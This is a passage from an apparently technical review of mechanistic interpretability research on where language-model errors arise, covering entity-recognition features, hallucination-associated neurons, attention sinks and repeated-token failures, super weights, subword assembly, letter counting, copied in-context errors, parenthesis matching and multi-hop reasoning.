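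Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four entity types. In Gemma 2 2B, this separation grew until around layer 9, about a third of the way through the model's 26 layers, and then levelled off.

Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of this model decline nearly every question, while strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often than usual. The added vectors were about twice as large as the residual stream, so these effects could partly reflect an unnatural disturbance. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often, which is better evidence because this method doesn't add a large vector.

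The features also affect later layers. Heads 18.5 and 20.3, which extract facts about an entity, normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names. So a late head can fail to extract an attribute because of a signal that arose around layer 9, and an apparent selection error may have started with recognition.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe this process in more detail for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more interpretable stand-in for the model's MLP neurons, with 30 million features, and used it to draw attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt. They then tested the proposed connections by changing features in the original model.

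According to this account, the model's default output is a refusal. Features that promote "can't answer" are active whenever a user asks the assistant something, unless features for known entities and known answers suppress them. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the known-entity features are active and the model outputs "basketball". When the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented name, those features are inactive and the model outputs an apology. Artificially activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model output seemingly random sports, including chess.

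This can misfire and cause a hallucination. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active. Suppressing these features strongly enough strengthened the "can't answer" features, and the model eventually declined to answer.

The early recognition may have been correct here, since Karpathy's name is familiar. The mistake was treating a familiar name as evidence that the model could name a paper. If so, the fault lies in how later features use the recognition signal, as in the toy model, where the late part gives the wrong weight to a correct lookup. The repair produces a refusal rather than a correct title, so it does not show whether the model had learned one.

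Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Michael Jordan question. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Across all their work, attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

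### A few neurons that predict wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for single neurons instead of features. They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For every neuron they measured how large its contribution was compared with the output of its whole MLP block:

contribution = size of what the neuron writes / size of what its MLP block writes

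They then trained a classifier to recognize wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty that sets most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are called H-neurons, short for hallucination-associated neurons. In the six models tested, these neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons.

These few neurons predict errors fairly well. In Gemma 3 27B, the classifier detected wrong trivia answers with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for a classifier using the same number of random neurons. It also worked on biomedical questions and, except in Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about things that do not exist. In that model, its accuracy on those questions was 43.1%, worse than guessing. Classifiers trained on the chat models still worked on the corresponding base models, so the neurons' link with errors seems to arise in pre-training, before a model learns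 to act as an assistant.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the neurons play a causal role by multiplying their activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. They call this over-compliance and argue that hallucination is one form of it, because the model gives an answer when the right response is "I don't know."

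This is evidence that the neurons affect compliance, but none of the four tests measures how often a model gets ordinary facts wrong. The selection procedure also limits what such a test could show, because Gao and colleagues set the strength of the penalty partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions with the neurons suppressed. This favours sets of neurons that can be removed without much harm to trivia performance.

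### Why the follow-ups disagree

Two studies tested the effect on accuracy directly. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in two 34-layer models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version MedGemma 4B. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) studied five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and code.

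| | Cavus and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B | Cavus and colleagues, MedGemma 4B | Vaddi and Vaddi, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | General trivia | Biomedical | Six subjects |
| Measure | Accuracy | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
| Effect of zeroing H-neurons | 49.6% to 47.2% | 48.6% to 47.7% | Up 0.19 points |
| Zeroing random neurons | 48.2% | 50.4% | About no change |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the H-neurons as a group have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons. Both drops in accuracy are statistically significant, but the test compares the altered model with the intact one, not with a model whose random neurons were zeroed. In Gemma 3 4B, zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 points for the H-neurons. In MedGemma 4B, zeroing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the drop attributed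 to the H-neurons.

The direction of the effect also suggests that these neurons don't cause hallucinations. If they did, removing them should have made the model more accurate, but removing them and amplifying them both lowered accuracy. The neurons may help with factual answers in general, or any disturbance to the model may harm it slightly. Cavus and colleagues did not test other abilities, and they say they cannot rule out general damage.

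Their argument that no particular neurons are special is better supported. Of the 22 H-neurons they examined in Gemma 3 4B, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier had left out. When two neurons carry nearly the same signal, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and which one it keeps depends on small differences in the data. Refitting the classifier on resampled data therefore selected noticeably different neurons, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three question collections.

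Vaddi and Vaddi found that changing the neurons' activity had almost no effect on hallucination. Zeroing the neurons raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, which is well within chance, and tripling their activity changed it even less. The classifiers also transferred badly between subjects. Given one wrong and one right answer, a classifier rated the wrong one as more suspect 78% of the time on the subject it was trained on, but only 56% of the time on another subject (guessing gives 50%).

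The disagreement with Gao and colleagues arises mostly because the researchers measured different things. A model can become less willing to accept a false premise without becoming better at recalling capitals, and Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the neurons' causal role depends on the behaviour. The two follow-ups disagree less than they appear to. Cavus and colleagues' trivia result is a loss of one percentage point once the effect of random neurons is subtracted. Vaddi and Vaddi averaged over six subjects, most of them with multiple-choice answers or fixed categories, and always took the model's most likely output. A small disturbance changes the most likely output only when two options are nearly tied, and an effect confined to trivia could disappear in the average.

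Redundancy would explain why all the effects on accuracy are small. If many neurons carry the same signal, zeroing nine of them leaves the rest in place. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found this kind of redundancy in four models answering medical questions. Carefully selected neurons predicted errors better than random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and by 300 the two did equally well. Changing the selected neurons did not reliably control hallucination. Adjusting broader patterns across many neurons did not reliably control it either, so redundancy among single neurons may not be the whole explanation.

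### Where the signals lie

Most of the neurons that predict wrong answers lie beyond the first third of the network. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) ranked the neurons of three models using the same kind of facts as Yu and colleagues, and found little signal in the lower layers.

| | Token where the researchers looked | Where the signal was strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | End of the entity's name | From about layer 9 of 26 |
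| Vankadaru and colleagues | End of the prompt | Layers 10, 14, 15 and 17 in four 32-layer models |
| Derogar Odolou and colleagues | End of the prompt | Middle to late layers of models with 28 or 32 |
| Cavus and colleagues | The answer and the text around it | Recurring neurons in layers 16, 26 and 29 of 34 |

This doesn't refute Yu and colleagues, because they patched early MLP blocks at the subject, while most of these studies looked at later tokens. A classifier reading the last token tends to find the signal in later layers even when the mistake began early, because the information takes several layers to get there. A neuron in layer 26 that signals a wrong answer about Australia could be responding to a lookup that failed at the country's name twenty layers earlier, or to a correct lookup that a head in layer 20 misused. To tell these apart, researchers would need to take the state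 at the country's name from a wording of the question that the model answers correctly, patch it into the wording that fails, and check whether the late neuron's activity and the answer change together.

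## An early circuit that supports fluent text and causes a repetition error

When a user asks a language model to repeat one word many times, some models comply for a while and then drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to one or two neurons near the start of the network. The same neurons help the model write ordinary text, so removing them could stop the error but also damage the rest of the model's output. This is the clearest case so far of one early component behind both fluent text and an error, and the paper includes an intervention that targets the error without disrupting fluent text. Layer numbers in this section start at 0, so layer 1 is the second layer.

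### Attention sinks

In an ordinary transformer, a head's attention weights from any one token add up to 1, so the head must attend to something even when no earlier token is relevant. Many heads then put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this token an attention sink because it receives much attention and contributes little content.

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed how much models rely on the sink. To process long texts efficiently, they let models attend only to the most recent tokens, but perplexity surged once the models could no longer attend to the first tokens. Keeping the first four tokens alongside the latest 1,020 brought perplexity back to about normal. Replacing those four tokens with four line breaks worked about as well, so the models needed tokens at the start of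 the text, but it hardly mattered which ones.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives one explanation of why sinks are useful. Attention mixes information between tokens, and over many layers this can make the tokens' states too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to the sink adds almost nothing, which slows the mixing.

These models depend on sinks because they learned to generate text with them, but fluent text doesn't require sinks. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models with 152 million parameters and rescaled each head's output during training. This largely suppressed the sinks, and the models predicted text slightly better than standard ones (a validation loss of 2.74 instead of 2.78). Models that generate text by filling in masked words also lose little when researchers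 block their sinks, according to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Some newer models have a gate that lets a head output nothing, which removes the reason for a sink. Kimi K3, for example, has gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026). Such models may not make the repetition error, or may make it for other reasons.

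### A single weight that a model cannot do without

A sink token usually also has a few enormous values in its residual stream, sometimes thousands of times larger than the rest. Researchers call these massive activations.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to individual weights in early MLP blocks. A neuron writes to the residual stream by multiplying its activation by a list of output weights, one for each dimension of the stream. In Llama 7B, which has 32 layers, one output weight in layer 2 produces most of the massive activation. The researchers call it a super weight and set it to zero.

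| Llama 7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other very large weights zeroed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight zeroed, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Without this one weight, the model's output shifts towards very common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the massive activation recovers less than half of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in another way, perhaps through its effect at other tokens.

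Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models with published super weights, and perplexity rose enormously in all five. In Mistral 7B, zeroing one weight lowered accuracy on easy science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about chance level. They found no effect in five other models, but there they zeroed the largest weights instead of looking for the ones that produce massive activations, so those models may still have super weights.

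### How a model recognizes the first token

The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so each head's output there contains information from that token alone. At every later position, the output blends information from the current token and earlier ones.

Two groups tested whether this difference creates the sink. Li and colleagues prevented the token at position 10 in Llama 2 7B from attending to earlier tokens, and it became a new sink. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, did the same at position 16 in five models and measured the share of heads that gave this position more than 30% of their attention on average. That share rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama 2 7B and reached between 47% and 74% in three other models, but it rose only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. Making the change in just three early layers produced at least 90% of the effect.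 Changing the position that the encoding assigns to the first token had little effect on the sink.

In Llama 2 7B, the steps from there to the sink are fairly clear:

1. The attention block in layer 0 gives the first token an unblended output. Yona and colleagues found that a single neuron in that layer's MLP block perfectly separates first tokens from all others.
2. In layer 1, neuron 7890 responds strongly to the first token and writes a huge value into dimension 2533 of its residual stream.
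3. Layer 2 rescales the state before using it. Dimension 2533 is still about 260 times the average size of the others, so the first token now looks nearly the same to the attention heads whatever word it is. Many heads have learned to attend to a state of this form.

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations cause sinks in general. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that sinks consistently appear in the layers after massive activations begin, and treats the sinks as a consequence. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two occur together largely because of where modern transformers apply the rescaling step, and that changing this separates them. In Mistral 7B, Kiya and colleagues moved the marker that normally opens a text to position 16, and a sink formed there before the massive activation did. Intervening on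 the neurons that create massive activations may therefore control sinks better in some models than in others.

### Why a long repetition looks like a first token

Suppose a prompt contains a short instruction followed by the word "the" a thousand times. Nearly every token that the last "the" can attend to is another "the". A weighted average of identical contributions equals any one of them, so the attention output at the last "the" is almost the same as if "the" were the only word in the text.

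Yona and colleagues prove that the difference disappears as the repetition gets longer. For one layer, with k tokens before the repetition and n copies of the word,

difference from a lone token ≤ C × k / n

where C depends on the model's weights but not on n. They extend the result to a network with any number of layers. Encoding each token's position does not prevent this, because the encoding affects how much attention each token receives but not the content that the head blends.

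The constant C matters in practice. Suppose the instruction has 10 tokens, and a head gives each of them 20 times as much attention as it gives each copy of "the". The instruction still receives 80% of the attention after 50 copies, but only 17% after 1,000 and 2% after 10,000. Heads in the first layer of Llama 2 do attend more to tokens that differ from the current one, so one would expect a large number of repetitions.

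| Model (32 layers each) | Repetitions needed for a sink | Layer | Neurons responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | 2 | 7003 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 1 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 1 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 1 | 7310, 8572 |

Yona and colleagues found the neurons by listing those that write the largest vectors at the first token and zeroing them. This shrank the residual stream at both the first token and the repeated words, which shows that the same neurons enlarge it in both places. When the neurons are intact, the repeated words receive about as much attention in the middle layers as a first token normally does, and the model's output drifts.

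Kiya and colleagues separately tested sequences of 64 tokens with no opening marker. When all 64 were the same word, massive activations appeared at every position in Llama 3.2 3B. When one of the first three tokens was a different word, the activations faded after that word. Just over 60 copies are evidently too few to cancel the effect of even one different word, which fits the much larger numbers in the table. The pattern was clear in three of the five models, weaker in Mistral 7B and barely present in Pythia 1B.

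### Removing the neurons or correcting them

In at least three of the four models, the neurons that cause the repetition error are also the ones with super weights. The super weights that Yu, Wang and colleagues list for Llama 1 7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are output weights of neurons 7003, 7890 and 7310, respectively. In Llama 2 7B, the super weight connects neuron 7890 to dimension 2533, the same connection that Li and colleagues describe.

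Zeroing one of these neurons removes its entire output, including the part that passes through the super weight. In Llama 1 7B and Mistral 7B, removing that weight alone destroys the model's ability to write, so zeroing the whole neuron very probably does too. Yona and colleagues report how zeroing changes the size of the residual stream but not the model's text. A researcher who counted only repetition errors might record a complete success even if the model could no longer write.

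The proposed repair leaves the neuron unchanged at the first token. It records the neuron's value at the second token, where it is normally small, and sets the neuron to that value at every later position, including those of tokens the model generates.

| What the neuron writes | At the first token | At an ordinary later token | Late in a long repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | Large | Small | Large |
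| Neuron zeroed | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Conditional fix | Large | Small | Small |

The fix keeps the legitimate sink and removes only the false ones. It had little effect on five standard tests:

| Score before and after the fix | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29.81 to 29.93 | 41.20 to 42.17 | 53.41 to 52.58 |
| HellaSwag | 56.97 to 56.95 | 57.12 to 57.13 | 56.23 to 55.75 |
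| TruthfulQA | 31.21 to 29.38 | 34.15 to 34.39 | 53.37 to 52.26 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 69.93 to 69.93 | 68.98 to 69.06 | 69.30 to 68.82 |
| ARC (science) | 41.89 to 42.15 | 43.52 to 43.34 | 50.17 to 49.66 |

Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible, which is fair for the two Llama models apart from the drop of 1.83 points on TruthfulQA. Mistral lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on every test, so the fix may cause a small but real decline in its performance. That decline is still tiny compared with the collapse caused by removing Mistral's super weight.

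There is much less evidence that the fix repairs the error than that it is harmless. The standard tests contain no long repetitions, so they measure only side effects. Yona and colleagues illustrate the repair with sample outputs from Llama 1 before and after the change. They give no success rate over many words and lengths, so we don't know how often a corrected model keeps repeating the word.

The account is also incomplete. In Llama 2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" creates no sink, and nobody has established why. The behaviour of the first attention layer was specific to Llama 2, so other models must recognize the first token somewhat differently. The convergence proof covers the whole network, not just these neurons. After enough repetitions, the state at the last word contains almost no information about the instruction, with or without a false sink, and the fix cannot restore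 it.

The fix also assumes that the second token is ordinary. If a text had no opening marker and began with the repeated word, the second token would get the same unblended output as the first. The neuron's value at the second token would then already be large, and the fix would copy that value to every later position.

Strictly speaking, the error originates in layer 0, the first attention layer, whose method of recognizing a first token works on normal text but fails on long repetitions. It gives the neurons in layer 1 or 2 nearly identical input for a repeated word and a genuine first token, so they respond to both in the same way. These neurons are still a convenient place to stop the error, because the two cases that need different treatment occur at different positions.

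### When a model fails to join the pieces of a word

Almost all text also requires early layers to join the pieces of words that the tokenizer has split. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) studied how this works and when it fails, mostly in Llama 2 7B.

Researchers split 8,933 English words that the model normally receives as one token, then compared its state at the last piece with its state for the intact word, at layer 30 of 32. Some splits produced a much closer match than others. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently reading the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Among the fifth of splits with states closest to the intact word's, the model's top prediction was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% among the least similar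 fifth.

To find the components involved, Busigin and Pinter paired a split that works, "po" + "or", with one that fails, "err" + "or". Both end in the same piece. Copying the output of layer 1's attention block at "or" from the first run into the second moved the final state 53% of the way towards "poor". In pairs that share their first piece instead, the same patch moved it only 1%, while copying the output of layer 1's MLP block moved it 53%. So attention brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP block combines it with the last one.

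Layer 1's attention also carries information between separate words, but with less effect. In pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", the attention patch closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. The patches changed the model's predictions as well as its internal states. Copying the attention output raised the rate at which the model's top prediction matched the one for the intact word, such as "poor", from 3.5% to 27.6%. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%.

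This is strong evidence that layer 1 helps assemble words, but the patches don't make the model read the failed words correctly. They make it read "error" as "poor". Copying states from a split the model reads correctly into a split of the same word that it misreads, such as from "ad" + "vanced" into "advance" + "d", would directly test whether a fault in these layers explains the failure.

Ablation points to the same depth. Zeroing layer 1's MLP output at the last piece lowered the similarity to the intact word from 0.95 to 0.78, and zeroing layer 0's lowered it by a similar amount. Zeroing any single MLP output beyond layer 3 left the similarity above 0.93.

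All twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested use the same two steps, though not always so early. For words split into two pieces, the steps are mostly complete by layer 1 to 3 in models that use rotary position encoding, such as Llama, and by layer 5 to 10 in models that learn a separate vector for each position. Words with more pieces take more layers, and for four-piece words BLOOM-7B1 takes until layer 17 of 30, well past the first third of the network.

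A simple classifier can predict from a model's early layers whether the model will properly combine the pieces of a split word. At layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, it ranks a good split above a bad one 94% of the time for words on their own and 97% for words in Wikipedia sentences. These figures are somewhat inflated because Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60% of splits, which are the hardest to classify. In the other models, accuracy on this measure ranged from 76% to 99%.

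None of this shows that failed assembly causes wrong answers later. Busigin and Pinter measured the next word after a split, not the answer to a question that depends on the word, and a longer context might let the model recover. To test this, one could ask the model a factual question containing a badly split word, then copy in the early state from a good split. If this restored the right answer and a state from an unrelated word did not, the wrong answer would depend on the failed assembly.

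Even that experiment would cover only words that tokenizers normally keep as a single token. Tokenizers always split rare surnames and technical terms, where failures probably matter most, so these words have no single-token version for comparison.

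## Errors that arise after sound early processing

If a model assembled a word badly, the resulting error would start in the first few layers. For other errors, researchers have argued that the early layers provide what the model needs and a later part of the network causes the error. Examples include miscounted letters, copied mistakes, unbalanced parentheses and wrong answers to two-step questions.

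### A letter count that does not reach the answer

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* reports tests of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were 1, 2 and 3 equally often. The models scored close to 33%, the rate expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while Llama gave all three answers about equally often, whatever the word.

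The right count nevertheless seemed to be present inside the models. For each letter and layer, the researchers trained a linear classifier to read the count from the residual stream. At the last token of the word, average accuracy was above 80% in most layers, even when the model then answered wrongly. At the last token of the prompt, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%.

These figures don't prove that the models had counted anything. The researchers kept the test words out of the training set, so the classifier could not memorize whole words. But different words can share pieces, and a classifier can learn that "ing" and "tion" each add one i. The classifier would then be doing the addition, and the model would only have stored how each piece is spelled. Training classifiers on letters that the prompt doesn't ask about would be one way to check this. If they did equally well, the model's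 state would contain the word's spelling rather than an answer to the question.

The evidence for late suppression comes from the logit lens. On about 100 prompts that a model got wrong, the researchers followed this gap through the layers:

gap = probability of the model's answer − probability of the right answer

In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the second-to-last MLP block widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the last attention block by 9 and the last MLP block by 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last MLP block accounted for nearly all of the widening, about 7.5 points.

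But the wrong answer's lead over the right one has to be positive at the end, because the researchers chose prompts where a wrong answer won. The lead can also grow while the right answer becomes more probable. If the right answer rises from 1% to 30% and the wrong one from 1% to 40%, the lead grows from 0 to 10 points, although nothing has suppressed the right answer. A more direct test would be to remove the last MLP block and count how many answers the model gets right.

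The patching experiments don't show how an error arises either. They show how a correct preference travels through the network, because the researchers used only pairs in which the model favoured the right count on the original prompt, giving it a higher logit than the average of its two strongest rivals. They made the other prompt by changing the word or the letter, so the model didn't necessarily make a mistake on that one. One head, 32.4, did seem to work against the right answer. The paper places it in the final layer, but layer 32 is not the last of the model's 36.

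The drop in accuracy between the word and the end of the prompt suggests another explanation. Qwen may often answer 1 because that is its default when too little information about the count reaches the end of the prompt. The error would then originate in the middle layers, which would have failed to pass the count on.

### Late heads that copy wrong examples

Removing late components did improve the answers when the examples in the prompt were misleading. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task before each question. The labels were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way, for example with every vegetable labelled "sport". They then used the logit lens to measure accuracy at each layer, as if the model had stopped there.

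Right and wrong examples led to similar accuracy in the early layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy rose with right examples and fell with wrong ones. To find out which late components were responsible, Halawi and colleagues zeroed everything after layer 16, only the attention heads there, or only the MLP blocks there.

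| GPT-J, average accuracy on 14 datasets | Wrong examples | Right examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Late attention heads zeroed | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Late MLP blocks zeroed | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Late layers zeroed | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Wrong examples lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 points, and zeroing the late heads recovered 10 of them. The same ablation lowered accuracy by only one point when the examples were right, so general damage cannot explain the result. Zeroing the late heads did not help GPT-NeoX, whose accuracy with wrong examples fell slightly, from 45.2% to 44.4%.

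A few heads in GPT-J did much of the copying. Using a toy dataset, Halawi and colleagues picked five heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the question. Zeroing these heads narrowed the gap between right and wrong examples by an average of 38.9% on the 14 other datasets, while zeroing five random heads barely helped. On the toy dataset, the five heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's.

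These heads pass on a falsehood that comes from the prompt. Copying the label of a similar example is appropriate when the examples are correct, so the heads are arguably working properly on bad input. Stopping early improved accuracy on most datasets even when the examples were correct, so part of the gain may be unrelated to false examples.

*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec et al., 2026) reports the same peak in the middle of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and uses it to build a safeguard. The model stops at the first layer where its confidence in an answer passes a threshold. If no layer is confident enough, the model answers from the question alone, without the examples. When the examples were wrong, stopping early did better than running the full model on most datasets over a wide range of thresholds.

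However, Wynn and colleagues don't let the model stop in the first half of its layers, because early readouts are often confident and wrong. The mid-network peak is therefore evidence that answers get worse in later layers, but not that the first third of the network processed the input correctly.

### Unreliable components that outvote reliable ones

A model may fail at a task even though one of its components solves it, because other components promote wrong answers more strongly. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) argue this about code in *Failure by Interference*. They gave seven models unfinished lines of Python such as "print(str(str(str(123", which needs four closing parentheses. These models have a single token for each number of closing parentheses from one to four. All seven handled one or two perfectly, but most did badly with three or four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right.

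The researchers applied the logit lens to the last-token outputs of each attention head and of neurons relevant to parentheses. They counted a component as right when it ranked the correct token above the other three. Of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama 7B, 27 were at least 70% accurate for just one of the four parenthesis counts, six for two and one for all four. This last head, L30H0, is near the end of the model's 32 layers and was almost 100% accurate, compared with 96% for the full model.

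The comparison favors the head, which had to choose among only four tokens while the model had to choose among its whole vocabulary. Still, L30H0 could not be this accurate unless the earlier layers had supplied enough information about the open parentheses. The head's accuracy is better evidence of this than a classifier's accuracy, because the head is part of the model.

Rai and colleagues then ranked the components by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2, a method they call RASteer. Strengthening ten of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads raised its accuracy with three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. Strengthening 60 heads brought every model to about 100%, except GPT-2 Small with four parentheses.

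Strengthening 20 heads did little harm to general coding ability. CodeLlama solved one fewer of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, Pythia solved one more, and Llama 2 solved nine more. But the parentheses test is very narrow. The prompts for each number of parentheses differ only in a three-digit number, so a perfect score on 150 of them shows little more than success on one would.

The repair also does not show that unreliable components caused the errors. Strengthening anything that favours the right token will eventually put that token ahead, whatever caused the error. In Pythia, strengthening either of two sets of four heads, with no head in common, was enough to repair the errors. Weakening the unreliable components would be a better test of the explanation.

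Even if these components did cause the errors, they may have received bad input. The method covers only components that write directly to the logits at the last token. If an early layer gives a late head the wrong number of open parentheses, the method records only that the late head is unreliable. L30H0's success doesn't rule this out, since other heads may read different information.

Interventions on components that work at earlier tokens can have large effects. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten well-chosen heads brought accuracy to about 100%. Strengthening five more, which affect the answer only indirectly, reduced it to 4%.

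### An intermediate answer that may come too late

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon before it can look up Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied errors on such questions in six models. They kept only cases where the model could name the performer and Lennon's spouse separately but failed the combined question.

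"Hopping Too Late" proposes that when a model completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the early layers identify Lennon at the word "Imagine", attention carries this information to the last token, and later layers look up his spouse. If the information reaches the last token too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse.

To find out when the name appears, they used Patchscopes, which copies an internal state into another prompt so that the model describes the state in words. They also tried a repair called back-patching, which puts a state from a later layer back into an earlier layer at the same token, so the model processes it again with the layers in between.

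| Model | Layers | Average layer where the intermediate name is first readable: right answers | The same: wrong answers | Errors corrected by back-patching at "Imagine" | At the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
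| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The evidence for a delay is weak. Only Llama 3 8B shows a clear delay, of three layers, and in two models the name appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong. The averages also exclude cases where Patchscopes never found the name, which made up 22% to 59% of the total.

The back-patching results look stronger, but Biran and colleagues counted an error as corrected if any combination of source and target layer produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 combinations. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the right answer by chance, 63% of errors (1 − 0.998⁴⁹⁶) would appear correctable. The attempts are not independent, so the true rate of chance corrections is probably lower. Back-patching states from unrelated questions would have measured that rate, but the paper describes no such control.

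### Slow early layers or missing facts in late ones

If this account is right, the model would have answered correctly had the early layers identified Lennon sooner, or had the later layers also contained the fact about his spouse. Which layers are at fault depends on which of these two changes is used for comparison. Strictly, the error originates in the later layers, because they receive the right name and produce the wrong answer.

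In the four Llama models, back-patching corrected more errors at the last token than at "Imagine". Biran and colleagues suggest that the later stage therefore fails more often. However, the difference was as small as half a point, and it was reversed in both Pythia models.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence from a much smaller model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts, some of which appeared in two-step questions and others only on their own. The model learned every fact, but it could answer new two-step questions only if the fact needed for the second step had appeared in such questions during training.

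To check the first step, the researchers replaced the intermediate entity's state at layer 5 with a state for the same entity from a different fact. As training progressed, the model more often gave the right answer despite the swap, so the lower layers had learned to represent the entity in a consistent form that the upper layers could use.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to how the model learns single facts. The lower layers find the answer to a single-fact question by themselves, so the upper layers learn only to turn that answer into an output token. The upper layers never learn to look up the fact themselves when a two-step question requires it.

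Two fixes support this explanation. Training only the upper layers on the missing facts, using internal states instead of tokens as input, substantially improved the failing answers. Sharing weights between the top four and bottom four layers also solved the problem, since both halves of the network then contain the same facts.

This study comes close to showing that the errors arise late, because the intermediate result is correct and a repair confined to the upper layers works. The evidence would be more convincing if the same amount of extra training had failed when applied to the lower layers. Large models are also trained on the same fact in many different contexts, so their upper layers may learn more than those of this small model.

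In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute that models generally take the steps in order. They used Patchscopes on questions with two to four steps. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer was readable at an earlier layer than the first intermediate entity in 37% of two-step questions and 70% of four-step ones. These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly and for which both the answer and the intermediate entity were readable.

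On one account, the early layers recall many related facts at once, and later attention heads select the answer. When the model failed, the later facts were less readable in the early layers and the final answer stood out less in the late ones. On this account, back-patching works because it makes up for weak early recall, so the errors arise partly in the early layers.

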